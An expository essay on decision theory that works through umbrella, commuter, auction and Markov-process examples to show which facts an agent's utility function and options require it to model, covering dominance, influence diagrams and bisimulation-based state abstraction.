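# How an agent's utility function determines what it must model, and what its choices reveal about its beliefs

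## Setting out the decision problem

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses between actions when it does not know everything about its circumstances. The agent may be a person, an animal, a company, a thermostat or a computer program, so long as it can take more than one action and some results count as better than others. In the usual account of good choice, the agent's beliefs about the world and the value it places on each possible result together determine a ranking of the actions.

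An agent that does well seems to need some knowledge of how its world works. How much it must know depends on what it values and on what its actions can do. A driver who reaches the airport on time presumably knows where the airport is, but need not know the depth of the river under the bridge. A thermostat can keep a room comfortable without any information about why the room loses heat. Decision theory has exact notation for what an agent values and for what its actions can do.

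### The parts of a decision

Much of the modern theory goes back to Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Savage distinguished the objects of an agent's beliefs from the objects of its desires. The objects of belief are features of the world that the agent does not control, which he called "states of the world". The objects of desire are the good or bad outcomes that ultimately matter to the agent. *Situation* is a less ambiguous term than "state", which has a second meaning in problems with many steps.

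The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. There are two situations s, rain and no rain, and two actions a, taking the umbrella and leaving it. The possible outcomes z are that the walker stays dry but has an umbrella to carry, gets wet, or stays dry with free hands. The *outcome mapping* ψ gives the outcome of each action in each situation, z = ψ(s, a). The *utility function* u assigns each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The walker's *belief* is the probability p(s) they assign to each situation.

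| | rain (p = 0.6) | no rain (p = 0.4) | expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

The last column comes from the formula for expected utility, which averages the utilities of an action's outcomes and weights each by the probability of the situation that leads to it:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) u(ψ(s, a)), summed over all situations s.

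Here the walker should take the umbrella, but changing the utilities can reverse that advice even if their order stays the same. The same encyclopedia entry replaces 0, 5 and 10 with 2, 4 and 8, which makes taking the umbrella worth 4 and leaving it worth 4.4. The probability of rain above which the walker should take the umbrella rises from one half to two thirds, and the probability here is 0.6. A utility function must therefore represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking. Its zero point and unit do not matter, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no choice. A constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same number, makes every action optimal. Savage excluded that case with an axiom (P5) under which the agent prefers at least one action to another.

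None of this describes what goes on inside the agent. A different encyclopedia article, also titled *Decision Theory*, treats expected utility as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. Rational agents act as if they maximise expected utility, but they may not have the concept.

The outcome mapping ψ and the utility function u affect the choice only through their combination, the *payoff table* v(s, a) = u(ψ(s, a)), so we can write EU(a) = Σ p(s) v(s, a). Suppose one person wants a lamp on, and moving its switch up turns it on. Another person wants a lamp off, and its switch is wired the other way, so that up turns it off. Both payoff tables give 1 to "up" and 0 to "down", so both people choose "up", and an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell which person wants their lamp on. For the same reason, what an agent must know depends on both its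 values and its surroundings.

The notation implicitly assumes that a situation and an action together fix exactly one outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice gives the example of a bet on a coin that nobody will toss if the agent declines. There may be no fact about how the coin would have landed, so several philosophers, including David Lewis, let ψ return chances of outcomes instead of the single outcome Savage used. The formula also weights each situation by its unconditional probability rather than its probability given the action. The two are equal when the action is no evidence about the situation, but they can differ in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled a box according to a forecast of the agent's choice. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about which weights are right in that case. The standard settings for theorems about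 models contain no such predictor.

Often the agent observes something before it acts, as the walker may look at the sky before deciding whether to take an umbrella. A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent might observe, or for each state or history it might find itself in. With two kinds of sky and two actions, there are four policies: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only under cloud, or take it only under a clear sky. An *optimal policy* has an expected utility at least as high as that of any other available policy, so several policies may be optimal at once. The *regret* of a policy is the best achievable expected utility minus the policy's own expected utility.

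### Three senses of "needing a model"

Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that "world model" now covers predictors of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. In a broad sense, a model is information about the environment that the agent's choices depend on, whatever form it takes inside the agent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines the term more strictly, as an internal model of the environment's hidden state, of how observations arise from that state, and of how actions change it. The claim that an agent needs a model can therefore be true in the broad sense but false in the strict one.

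In the weakest sense, a difference between two situations is *decision-relevant* if no single action is optimal for both. The difference between certain rain and certain dry weather is decision-relevant for the walker, who should take the umbrella in the rain and leave it in dry weather. We can establish this from the payoff table and the policy, without examining the agent's internals.

Another reading treats the policy as evidence about the environment and measures how much information it provides. Suppose a visitor to a casino knows that one of two levers pays, and thinks each is equally likely to be the one. A regular, whom the visitor knows to choose optimally, pulls the left lever. The visitor has gained one *bit*, the information needed to decide between two equally likely answers. Had the visitor already been 99 per cent sure of the left lever, watching the regular would have yielded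 only about 0.08 bits on average. The amount of information therefore depends on the observer's prior beliefs as well as on the policy. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) apply the idea to far larger environments. Their observer begins with a uniform distribution over all possible environments and learns which policy is optimal, and they calculate the expected fall in the observer's uncertainty.

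The most demanding reading requires the agent to contain a part that represents the environment. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) makes this a condition of agency. The agent it describes builds a representation of its surroundings and its own place in them, copies that representation once for each available action, works out in each copy what would follow from the action, and performs the action with the best predicted outcome.

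Most theorems on the subject are about how the best action varies or how much a policy reveals. They don't establish the agent's internal structure, and the researchers who proved them usually say so. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form an internal model must take. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show how to extract a model from the choices of an agent that can achieve many goals, but note that their proof leaves open whether the agent uses such a model for planning or anything else.

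A lookup table shows why the gap exists. Suppose the walker's policy is written on a card: take the umbrella if it is cloudy, and leave it if it is clear. A machine that registers the sky and follows the card does exactly as well as a walker who imagines getting soaked. An observer who knows the walker's utilities, and knows that the card is optimal, can infer that rain is more likely than not when it is cloudy. But the card doesn't mention rain, and nobody could use it alone to work out what happens to a person who goes out under cloud without an umbrella. Whoever wrote the card may have understood the weather or may have found the rule by trial and error, and the machine behaves identically in either case.

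The same separation appears in trained controllers. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) compares a controller that directly copies a demonstrator's actions with one that learns to predict actions and future observations jointly. The joint predictor may hold more information, but if both receive the same history, running the joint predictor in the standard way yields the same action rule as direct copying. To use its predictions to choose actions, a controller must also specify candidate actions, evaluate their consequences and compare the utilities.

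Adlam and colleagues reject the lookup table for realistic agents. A table for deciding between walking to campus and taking the bus would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus reliability, timing and goals, and thirty yes-or-no features make more than a billion combinations. They conclude that the agent must instead encode how each feature changes the utility of each action, for example that rain lowers the utility of walking. They are surely right about the size of the table, but their argument assumes limited storage as well as optimality, and it doesn't rule out compact rules that predict nothing. For example, the rule "take the umbrella when the clouds are dark" covers an enormous number of skies without forecasting anything.

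An agent's internal model may depend partly on who is observing the agent. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, rework an older claim that every good regulator of a system is a model of that system. In their version, an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial. They hold that the patterns that permit this interpretation are real features of the system, but that the observer attributes the beliefs, and a different observer might attribute different ones.

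### The present situation and the way actions work

Information can also differ in whether it is about the present situation or about how actions produce results. The walker gets the first kind by looking at the sky, and knowing that an umbrella keeps rain off is the second kind. An agent can have either kind without the other. For example, a newcomer at an unfamiliar control panel may see every dial perfectly and have no idea what the buttons do.

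Zhu sorts fields of research by this distinction. If the agent knows how the environment responds and sees its present state in full, the problem is one of control. If it knows the responses but sees only part of the state, it must estimate the rest, which engineers call filtering. If it does not know the responses, it must learn them from data or learn directly how to act. System identification and reinforcement learning study this case. Richens and colleagues use "world model" only for something that predicts what follows each action. They contrast it with representations of the present state alone, such as the position on a game board, which some researchers look for inside neural networks.

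The line between the situation and ψ can be drawn in more than one place, however. If a person does not know how a lamp is wired, we can count the wiring as part of the situation, give each possible wiring a probability, and again treat ψ as a known function. Beliefs can therefore be about how the environment responds to actions as well as about its present condition. Any theorem about what an agent must know depends on which of these things the agent is assumed to observe already.

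### Decisions over many steps

Harwood et al. and Richens et al. both model the environment as a *controlled Markov process*. It has finitely many states, a set of actions, and fixed *transition probabilities* for the next state, which depend only on the current state and action. A state is the condition of the environment at one step, and in both papers the agent sees it in full.

Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and at each step an operator either leaves it alone or opens it. A working machine that is left alone still works at the next step with probability 0.9. Opening it risks damage and lowers that probability to 0.7. A broken machine works at the next step with probability 0.1 if left alone and 0.6 if opened. These four probabilities describe the whole environment, since the probability that the machine is broken at the next step is one minus the probability that it works.

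So far nothing makes either state better than the other. Richens and colleagues define a controlled Markov process as a Markov decision process, the standard object of reinforcement learning, without its reward function and discount factor. *Reward* is utility that the agent receives step by step. Let it be 1 at each step when the machine works and 0 when it is broken. The value of a policy is then the discounted sum

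V = γ E[r(S₁)] + γ² E[r(S₂)] + γ³ E[r(S₃)] + …

where S₁ is the state after one step, S₂ the state after two, and so on; r is the reward for a state; and E stands for the expected value. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value. Discounting also keeps the endless sum finite. Over a fixed number of steps one can do without it and set γ = 1.

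There are four policies that depend on the present state alone. With γ = 0.9 their values are as follows.

| when working | when broken | value if it starts working | value if it starts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave alone | open | 7.77 | 7.40 |
| open | open | 6.03 | 5.93 |
| leave alone | leave alone | 5.79 | 3.21 |
| open | leave alone | 3.13 | 1.96 |

Some utility functions are not sums of this kind. An operator who cares only whether the machine ever breaks down assigns the same utility to every history with at least one breakdown, and no rewards on the two states can reproduce that. Harwood and colleagues use summed rewards because reinforcement learning does, but they acknowledge a debate about how fully such rewards capture the idea of a goal. Richens and colleagues instead state goals as conditions on the sequence of states and actions, such as reaching one state and then another.

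The formula for expected utility also applies to decisions with many steps if one treats a whole policy as the action, and the starting state and all the transition probabilities as the situation. A payoff table like the walker's can then list the value of each policy in each possible environment, with policies as rows and environments as columns. Suppose the operator does not know whether opening a working machine lowers its chance of still working to 0.7 or raises it to 0.95. The operator then does not know which column applies, which matters because the best policy in the second environment is to open the machine at every step.

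## Finding which facts can change the best action

To choose between two actions, an agent needs only the difference between their expected utilities. For actions a and b,

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ p(s) [v(s, a) − v(s, b)], summed over all situations s.

If both actions have the same utility in some situation, that situation adds nothing to the difference between their expected utilities, however good or bad it is for the agent. A fact can therefore change which action is best only by changing the probabilities of situations where the actions' utilities differ.

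*Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (Brodu, 2009) describes someone who must decide whether to set up equipment outdoors. Setting it up has a utility of 1 in sunshine and −2 in rain, because rain damages the equipment. Keeping it indoors has a utility of −1 in sunshine, because the owner misses an opportunity, and 0 in rain. Setting it up is better by 2 in sunshine and worse by 2 in rain, so the owner should set it up whenever sunshine is more likely than rain.

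The same procedure works for any single decision:

1. Write out the payoff table v(s, a).
2. For each pair of actions, take the difference v(s, a) − v(s, b) in every situation.
3. Find the beliefs at which each action is optimal, meaning that its expected difference from every other action is zero or more.
4. Merge beliefs that share an optimal action, since the agent can do the same thing at all of them.

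The conditions in step 3 are linear in the probabilities, so an action that is optimal at two beliefs is optimal at every mixture of them. The beliefs at which an action is optimal therefore form a single region without gaps. The equipment owner's two regions meet where the probability of sunshine is one half. The owner need not know whether that probability is 80 or 90 per cent, because the equipment goes outside in either case. Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, made a similar point about sequences of decisions. He warned researchers against summarising each successive belief by conventional measures such as means and variances, because the agent needs the optimal action instead.

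Step 3 can also eliminate actions. The walker in the earlier example gets 5 from taking an umbrella in any weather, and 0 in rain or 10 in dry weather from leaving it. Suppose a raincoat would give 3 in rain and 6 in dry weather. The walker can rule it out, even though it beats the umbrella when it's dry and beats going without when it rains. The umbrella has a higher expected utility than the raincoat if the probability of rain is at least 1/2, and leaving the umbrella is better than the raincoat if the probability is lower.

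How many beliefs merge depends on the available actions. Marschak's example of a farmer is at the opposite extreme from the equipment owner. The farmer divides land between one crop that does better in wet weather and another that does better in dry weather. Let q be the probability of wet weather and a the share of land under the wet-weather crop. With the growth functions Marschak chose, the expected harvest works out as

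3/4 − q/2 + qa − a²/2,

which is highest at a = q. Every change in the farmer's belief changes the best division of the land, so no two beliefs merge and the farmer needs the exact probability. Farming almost optimally requires much less. A farmer who misjudges q by 0.1 loses only 0.005 from an expected harvest of at least 0.625.

### What the agent cannot influence

Suppose we add to each payoff a number f(s) that depends on the situation alone. In the difference between any two actions it cancels:

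[v(s, a) + f(s)] − [v(s, b) + f(s)] = v(s, a) − v(s, b).

If a fact adds the same amount to the payoff of every action, the agent's best action is the same whatever it believes about that fact. An agent may therefore care greatly about something it cannot affect and still not need to model it. For example, the equipment owner may care far more about a daughter's exam result than about the equipment. If a pass adds 1,000 to every payoff, the owner should still set up the equipment exactly when sunshine is more likely than rain.

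The argument holds only if the exam result doesn't change the differences in payoff between the actions. If a failed exam meant paying for another year of school, the family might be less able to afford damaged equipment, and then the result would matter to the choice. Something outside the agent's control can also be useful as evidence. A barometer reading may change the owner's belief about rain, even though looking at it doesn't change the weather and few people care about the reading for its own sake.

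Statisticians use the same cancellation when they subtract the best payoff in each situation from all the payoffs in that situation. The best action then scores 0, and any other action's shortfall is its regret. For the walker, leaving the umbrella behind has a regret of 5 in rain, and so does taking it in dry weather. Marschak notes that the subtraction does not affect comparisons between sources of information.

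We can use these regrets to work out whether a forecast is worth hearing. The walker assigns rain a probability of 0.6 and so takes the umbrella by default. Suppose a forecast is correct with probability c, whether the weather is wet or dry. After a forecast of dry weather, the walker should leave the umbrella only if 0.4 × c × 5 is at least 0.6 × (1 − c) × 5, which requires c to be at least 0.6. A forecast that is right 55 per cent of the time provides some information about rain, but the walker should take the umbrella either way. Marschak calls such an inquiry useless. He shows that with two actions and two situations, the value of such a forecast is constant up to a threshold of accuracy and then rises linearly.

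An agent can merge situations as well as beliefs. *The Payoff-Relevant Description of States and Acts* (Marschak, 1963) treats two situations as one if they have the same payoff under every action, and the term "payoff-relevant" for such descriptions goes back at least to this paper. Because f(s) cancels when the agent compares actions, it can also merge situations that have the same payoff differences between actions. For example, the owner can treat rain on the day of a passed exam and rain on the day of a failed one as the same situation, and needs only their combined probability.

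The fact that two situations have the same best action is enough reason to merge them only if the agent will know for certain which situation it is in. Suppose setting up the equipment is better than keeping it indoors by 2 in sunshine, worse by 2 in rain, and worse by 10 in hail. The owner should keep the equipment indoors if certain of rain or certain of hail. But if sunshine has a probability of 0.8, the owner should set up the equipment when the remaining 0.2 is for rain (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2) and keep it indoors when the remaining 0.2 is for hail (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4).

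### A commuter's choice

A commuter can walk to work without an umbrella, walk with one, or take the bus. It rains with probability r, and the road is jammed with probability j. If she walks without an umbrella and it rains, she gets wet and loses 1 unit of utility. The bus keeps her dry, but if the road is jammed, she is late and loses 2 units. Walking with an umbrella loses her 0.25 units whatever happens.

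| | dry, clear road | dry, jammed road | rain, clear road | rain, jammed road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| bus | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| walk with umbrella | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The expected utilities are −r for walking without the umbrella, −2j for taking the bus and −0.25 for taking the umbrella. The commuter therefore picks the action with the smallest number among r, 2j and 0.25. At r = 0.3 and j = 0.2 the numbers are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.25, so she should take the umbrella. At r = 0.1 and j = 0.2 they are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.25, so she should walk without it.

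A full belief about the four situations takes three numbers, because the four probabilities sum to 1. The commuter needs only r and j, because no action's payoff depends on rain and traffic together. At r = 0.3 and j = 0.2, the probability of rain and a jam together is 0.2 if jams occur only in the rain, 0 if they occur only in dry weather, and 0.06 if they are independent of the weather. She should take the umbrella in all three cases. She doesn't need precise values of r and j either. The umbrella is optimal whenever r is at least 0.25 and j is at least 0.125, so she can treat all beliefs in that range as the same.

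The correlation would matter if the payoffs were different. Suppose the bus stop has no shelter, so she also gets wet if it rains while a jam delays the bus. Her expected loss from taking the bus is then 2j plus the probability of rain and a jam together. At r = 0.3 and j = 0.1, this comes to 0.23 if rain and jams are independent, and the bus is best. If jams occur only in the rain, it comes to 0.3, and the umbrella is best.

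The correlation between rain and jams would also matter if she could look out of the window before choosing. With the original payoffs, r = 0.3 and j = 0.2, suppose she sees rain. If jams never coincide with rain, she knows the road is clear and should take the bus. If jams occur only in the rain, the probability of a jam rises to two thirds and she should take the umbrella. So the correlation doesn't affect her choice once r and j are fixed, but she may need it to work out how an observation changes them.

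### Ties and the smallest sufficient model

Now suppose the commuter knows the situation for certain before she leaves. If it is dry and the road is jammed, only walking is optimal. If it is raining and the road is clear, only the bus is optimal. If it is raining and the road is jammed, she should take the umbrella. If it is dry and the road is clear, walking and the bus are equally good, so she needs only three responses for the four situations.

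The tie gives her two ways to get by with less information. If she walks on every dry day, she needs to check the traffic only when it rains. If she takes the bus whenever the road is clear, she needs to check the weather only when the road is jammed. Both rules are optimal and use three responses, but they require different information, so there is no single minimal model of her surroundings.

Ties also prevent us from sorting situations into groups that share an optimal action. On a dry day with a clear road, walking and taking the bus are both optimal. Walking is also optimal on the dry, jammed day, and the bus is optimal on the rainy, clear day, but no action is optimal on both of those days. To find the smallest sufficient model, we have to find the smallest set of actions that includes an optimal action for every belief the agent may hold. This is a covering problem, in which each action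 "covers" the beliefs at which it is optimal. It can be hard to solve. We can turn any covering problem into a decision problem by letting actions stand for the available sets and situations for the items to cover, with a payoff of 1 if the chosen set contains the item and 0 if it doesn't, and no known method solves all large covering problems quickly.

Brodu avoids the search by using a stricter rule. Two conditions of a system count as the same "decisional state" only if they have exactly the same set of optimal choices and the same best expected utility. This always gives a unique grouping, but it can be finer than the agent needs. It would separate all four of the commuter's situations. It would also separate an 80 per cent chance of sunshine from a 90 per cent chance, because the equipment owner's best expected utility is 0.4 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, even though the equipment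 goes outside in both. Brodu's framework also assumes that a decision does not change the system, which is false when a doctor decides whether to give a patient a drug. In problems with many steps, an agent may have to distinguish situations that call for the same action now but different actions later.

Ties matter much less if the agent could hold any belief. If no two actions have identical payoffs in every situation, ties for the best action occur only on the boundaries between regions, and a slight change of belief can break them. In the commuter's case, the slightest doubt about rain or traffic can break the tie between walking and the bus. The smallest sufficient set therefore consists of every action that is uniquely optimal at some belief. The covering problem arises when the agent can hold only certain beliefs, for example because it always learns exactly which situation it is in.

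### When no model is needed

We can remove the commuter's need for a model by changing one component of her problem at a time. Suppose first that her utility function counts only wetness, so she no longer minds being late or carrying an umbrella. Taking the bus or walking with an umbrella then gives her a utility of 0 in every situation, while walking without an umbrella gives 0 or −1. She can take the bus every day without knowing anything about the weather or the traffic, even though she still prefers being dry to being wet.

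Alternatively, suppose the outcome mapping records only whether she arrives at work, and she strongly prefers arriving. All three actions get her there in every situation, so every entry in the payoff table is the same. A physical change to her surroundings can also be enough. If the town builds a roof over the footpath, walking has a utility of 0 in every situation under her original utility function, and no other action ever has a higher one.

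Finally, if her utility function is constant, every action is optimal, as in any other decision problem.

In each case, at least one action is at least as good as every other action in every situation. Such an action is *dominant*. (Some writers also require a dominant action to be strictly better than each alternative in at least one situation.) The general condition for needing no model is as follows:

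*An action a is optimal at every belief exactly when v(s, a) ≥ v(s, b) for every situation s and every other action b.*

To prove it, suppose first that the inequality holds for every situation s and every alternative action b, so every difference v(s, a) − v(s, b) is zero or more. Probabilities are never negative, so the expected difference Σ p(s) [v(s, a) − v(s, b)] is also zero or more at every belief, and a is optimal. Conversely, suppose that a is optimal at every belief, including the belief that gives one situation s a probability of 1. At that belief the expected utilities are v(s, a) and v(s, b), so v(s, a) ≥ v(s, b). The same argument applies to every situation and every alternative action.

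If the utility function is constant, all the differences are zero and every action meets the condition, so the agent needs no model. Constant utility isn't necessary for this, since the commuter who cares only about wetness needs no model either. Such cases are also a difficulty for the older claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it.

The second half of the proof assumes that the agent can be completely certain. If its beliefs stay within narrower limits, one action may be optimal for all of them without being dominant. In a town where r never exceeds 0.25 and j never falls below 0.125, the commuter with her original payoffs can always walk without an umbrella. But recommending that habit, unlike recommending a dominant action, requires facts about the town's weather and traffic.

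Dominance also occurs in real institutions, such as second-price auctions, where bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, explain that a winning bidder can never affect the price, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Suppose the item is worth 10 to a bidder who is considering bids of 8, 10 and 12. The bidder's profit depends on the highest rival bid as follows.

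| highest rival bid | bid 8 | bid 10 | bid 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bid of 10 is never worse than any other bid. Bidding lower risks losing the item when it could be bought for less than it is worth, and bidding higher risks paying more than it is worth. The bidder's profit depends heavily on the rivals, but the best bid doesn't. In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, the bidder would like to bid just above the highest rival, and so has reason to predict what the rivals will do. Ausubel and Milgrom consider it an advantage of the second-price rule that bidders have no incentive to spend money learning about their competitors.

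### Does the agent still need some knowledge?

An agent that calculates expected utilities needs a belief to supply the probabilities, even when it has a dominant action, but almost any belief will do. If the belief gives every situation some positive probability, however inaccurate, the action with the highest expected utility will be as good as the dominant action in every situation. To see this, suppose that a is dominant and that b has the same expected utility. The differences v(s, a) − v(s, b) are all zero or more, and their average with positive weights is zero, so each must be zero.

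If an agent's beliefs rule out some situations, actions that are not dominant can seem as good as the dominant one. For example, a bidder who is certain that the highest rival bid is 7 will consider bids of 8, 10 and 12 equally good, although only 10 is dominant. If the bidder chooses 12 and the rival bids 11, the bidder loses 1. This problem cannot arise with a constant utility function, because every choice has the same utility.

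The agent does need the right probabilities to predict how well it will do, and a different choice may depend on that prediction. With an entry fee of 1, the bidder would lose money by entering the auction if the highest rival bid were 11, and make a profit of 2 if it were 7. The bidder would therefore need a belief about the rivals' bids to decide whether to enter, but still not to decide what to bid.

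A stronger objection is that an agent must at least know its own options and values. The bidder who bids 10 has to know that the item is worth 10. If the bidder is unsure of its value, for example because it is a painting that may be a forgery, then the value is part of the situation and the bidder does need information about it. The theorem shows that an agent with a dominant action needs no information about which situation it is in, but the theorem takes the payoff table as given. Anyone working out which action is dominant has to know at least how the payoffs compare. An agent that always takes the dominant action needn't know even that, but someone or something must have selected that action.

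Which facts a bidder needs also depends on the options it has. Ausubel and Milgrom discuss an extension of the second-price rule to several items, in which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part, as measured by their bids. In one of their examples, a company offers 2 billion dollars for a pair of radio licences and has no use for just one. A second bidder values a single licence at 0.5 billion and the pair at 1 billion, so it loses if it bids honestly. But if it can enter under two names and bid 2 billion for one licence under each, it wins both and pays nothing. Had the company offered 3 billion, the second bidder would have paid 1 billion for each licence, twice what the pair is worth to it. Honest bidding is therefore dominant only if such tricks are unavailable, and a bidder that can use false names needs to predict its rival's bid.

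An agent might also not know what its actions do. We can then treat each possible outcome mapping as part of the situation, as with the wiring of the lamp. If the agent has at least two actions and any outcome mapping is possible, only a constant utility function makes a model unnecessary. When the agent prefers outcome z₁ to outcome z₂, each action has a possible mapping under which it leads to z₁ and all the others lead to z₂. Each action is therefore the only optimal one under some mapping, so none is dominant. Harwood and colleagues likewise have to exclude only constant reward functions when they calculate how many bits an optimal policy provides.

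## Leaving out what does not matter when choices follow one another

When the environment has many features or the agent makes several decisions, a payoff table is too large to be practical for working out what the agent must know. An *influence diagram* represents the same problem as a graph, with nodes for chance variables, decisions and utility. Arrows into a chance or utility node come from the things it directly depends on, while arrows into a decision node come from what the agent knows when it decides.

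*Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 1998) shows how to find the *requisite* information in such a diagram, meaning the probabilities one might need to solve the problem. The method uses only the arrows, so one can apply it before estimating any probabilities.

### Following the arrows

Suppose a commuter hears a weather forecast and then chooses between walking and taking the bus. The diagram shows influences as arrows, which run from rain to forecast, from both rain and roadworks to traffic jam, and from forecast to decision. She minds getting wet and paying the bus fare but doesn't mind being late, so the arrows into the utility node come from rain and the decision.

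The node at the start of an arrow is the *parent* of the node at its end, which is its *child*. Shachter's procedure follows an imaginary ball that can travel along arrows in either direction:

1. Count the decision, and everything the agent knows when making it, as known. Ignore the arrows into the decision node.
2. Start the ball at the utility node and send it to that node's parents.
3. If the ball reaches an unknown node from a child, send it on to all the node's parents and children. If it comes from a parent, send it on to the children only.
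4. If the ball reaches a known node from a child, stop it. If it comes from a parent, send it back to all the node's parents.
5. List every chance node at which these rules sent the ball to the parents, even if the node has none. The agent may need the probabilities for these nodes and needs no others.

The ball bounces back in step 4 because a known effect is evidence about its causes, as the forecast is about rain.

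In the commuter's diagram, the ball goes from utility to the decision, where it stops, and to rain. From rain it goes to the forecast, where it bounces back, and to the jam, where it can go no further. It never reaches the roadworks. She therefore needs the probability of rain (one number) and the probability of each forecast given the weather (two numbers). She can leave out the probability of roadworks (one number) and the probability of a jam in each combination of weather and roadworks (four numbers).

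Now suppose she buys a good raincoat and gets a job where lateness matters. An arrow from the jam to the utility node replaces the one from rain. The ball goes from utility to the jam, from there to rain and roadworks, and from rain to the forecast, so she may need all eight numbers, even though neither the weather nor the traffic has changed. If she can also check a live traffic map before leaving, she knows whether there is a jam, so the ball stops there and she needs no probabilities.

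| utility depends on her choice and | she knows | probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| rain | forecast | 3 |
| jam | forecast | 8 |
| jam | forecast, jam | 0 |
| nothing else | forecast | 0 |

The list can be too long, because the arrows show that one thing may depend on another but not how. So Shachter says only that requisite information "might" be needed. If the bus were free and the commuter minded only getting wet, the bus would be dominant and she could ignore the weather. But the diagram would be the same, so the procedure would still list three numbers.

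When there are several decisions, Shachter starts with the last one and works backwards. He finds which observations the last decision may depend on, then treats that decision as a fixed rule that uses them. For the decision before it, the ball starts from those observations and from any utility that this earlier decision affects directly. The computation takes time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows.

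In Shachter's example, someone designs an experiment, sees its result and then acts. The design has a cost, and the benefit depends on the act and on an unknown condition of the world. Past records provide some evidence about that condition. The experimenter may need the probabilities of the condition, of the records and of the result, but does not need those of the result if the condition itself will be observed before acting.

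In that case, the procedure still lists the probabilities of the condition and the records. Shachter points out that these probabilities can't affect the choice of design if total utility is benefit minus cost. The expected benefit is then the same under every design, so it cancels. The experimenter needs those probabilities only to predict how well the plan will turn out.

### Merging states

An influence diagram either includes a variable or leaves it out, but a fact may matter in some states and not in others. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of people who walk from the bedroom to the kitchen without thinking about where their car is. They do have to think about it when they leave for work.

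In a controlled Markov process, an agent can handle this by merging states that it need not tell apart. It isn't enough that the states have the same reward now, since they may lead to different futures. The standard test is *bisimulation*, which Givan, Dean and Greig developed for these processes. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) states it, two states may belong to the same group only if, for every action,

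- they give the same immediate reward, and
- they give the same probability of moving into each group.

The definition refers to the groups it defines, but we can find them by starting with groups that are too large and splitting them. We first put all states with the same rewards together, then split any group whose members have different probabilities of entering some group. Each split may expose further differences, so we repeat this until nothing splits. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted such a procedure from automata theory and showed that it finds the coarsest grouping that meets the definition.

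Suppose an agent is on the left or the right and carries a lamp that is red or blue. It can stay, which changes nothing, or cross to the other side, which also turns the lamp red. A red lamp stays red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step on the left and 0 for each step on the right. The lamp's colour affects neither the agent's reward nor its movement.

Someone who doesn't know these rules must learn where each action leads from each state. There are four states and two actions. Each state-action pair has four possible next states, whose probabilities sum to 1, so three of them are free. The full model therefore has 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 free transition probabilities. Bisimulation merges red and blue on each side because they have the same rewards and the same probabilities of leading to the left or right. The reduced model has 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 free probabilities, one for the chance that each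 action from each side leads to the left.

If the reward is the same everywhere, all the states start in one group. Every action leads back into that group with probability 1, so the group never splits, and the resulting one-state process has no free transition probabilities.

Now suppose a blue lamp adds a bonus b to the reward at each step. At b = 2 the four states have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so none of them merge, and the agent needs all 24 numbers to reproduce the process. The colour now affects the best action too. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the value of a state includes the present reward, as is usual in reinforcement learning. An agent on the right with a blue lamp gets 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 by staying for ever. If it crosses, it gets 2 now and 1 at every later step, which comes to 2 + 9 = 11. It should therefore stay, but with a red lamp it should cross.

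Bisimulation can also separate states that have the same best action. At b = 0.5 the four rewards still differ, so bisimulation again merges none of the states. But staying on the right with a blue lamp is worth 5 and crossing is worth 9.5, so the agent should cross whatever the colour. The colour affects the best action only if b exceeds 1.

### Coarser mergers and what can go wrong

In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman arranged the mergers earlier researchers had proposed into five types, from finest to coarsest. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each type preserves and whether an agent can safely use it. "Planning" in the table means finding the best policy for the merged process. *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, by repeatedly moving each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted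 value of the best action in the next state.

| merged states agree on | planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions between groups | optimal | optimal |
| the value of every action under every policy | optimal | optimal |
| the value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | optimal | optimal |
| the best action and its value | optimal | optimal choices, but the estimates may never settle |
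| the best action only | may fail | may fail |

The type in the top row is usually called bisimulation, as in the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022). *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* distinguishes bisimulation from model irrelevance and finds that bisimulation can merge more states.

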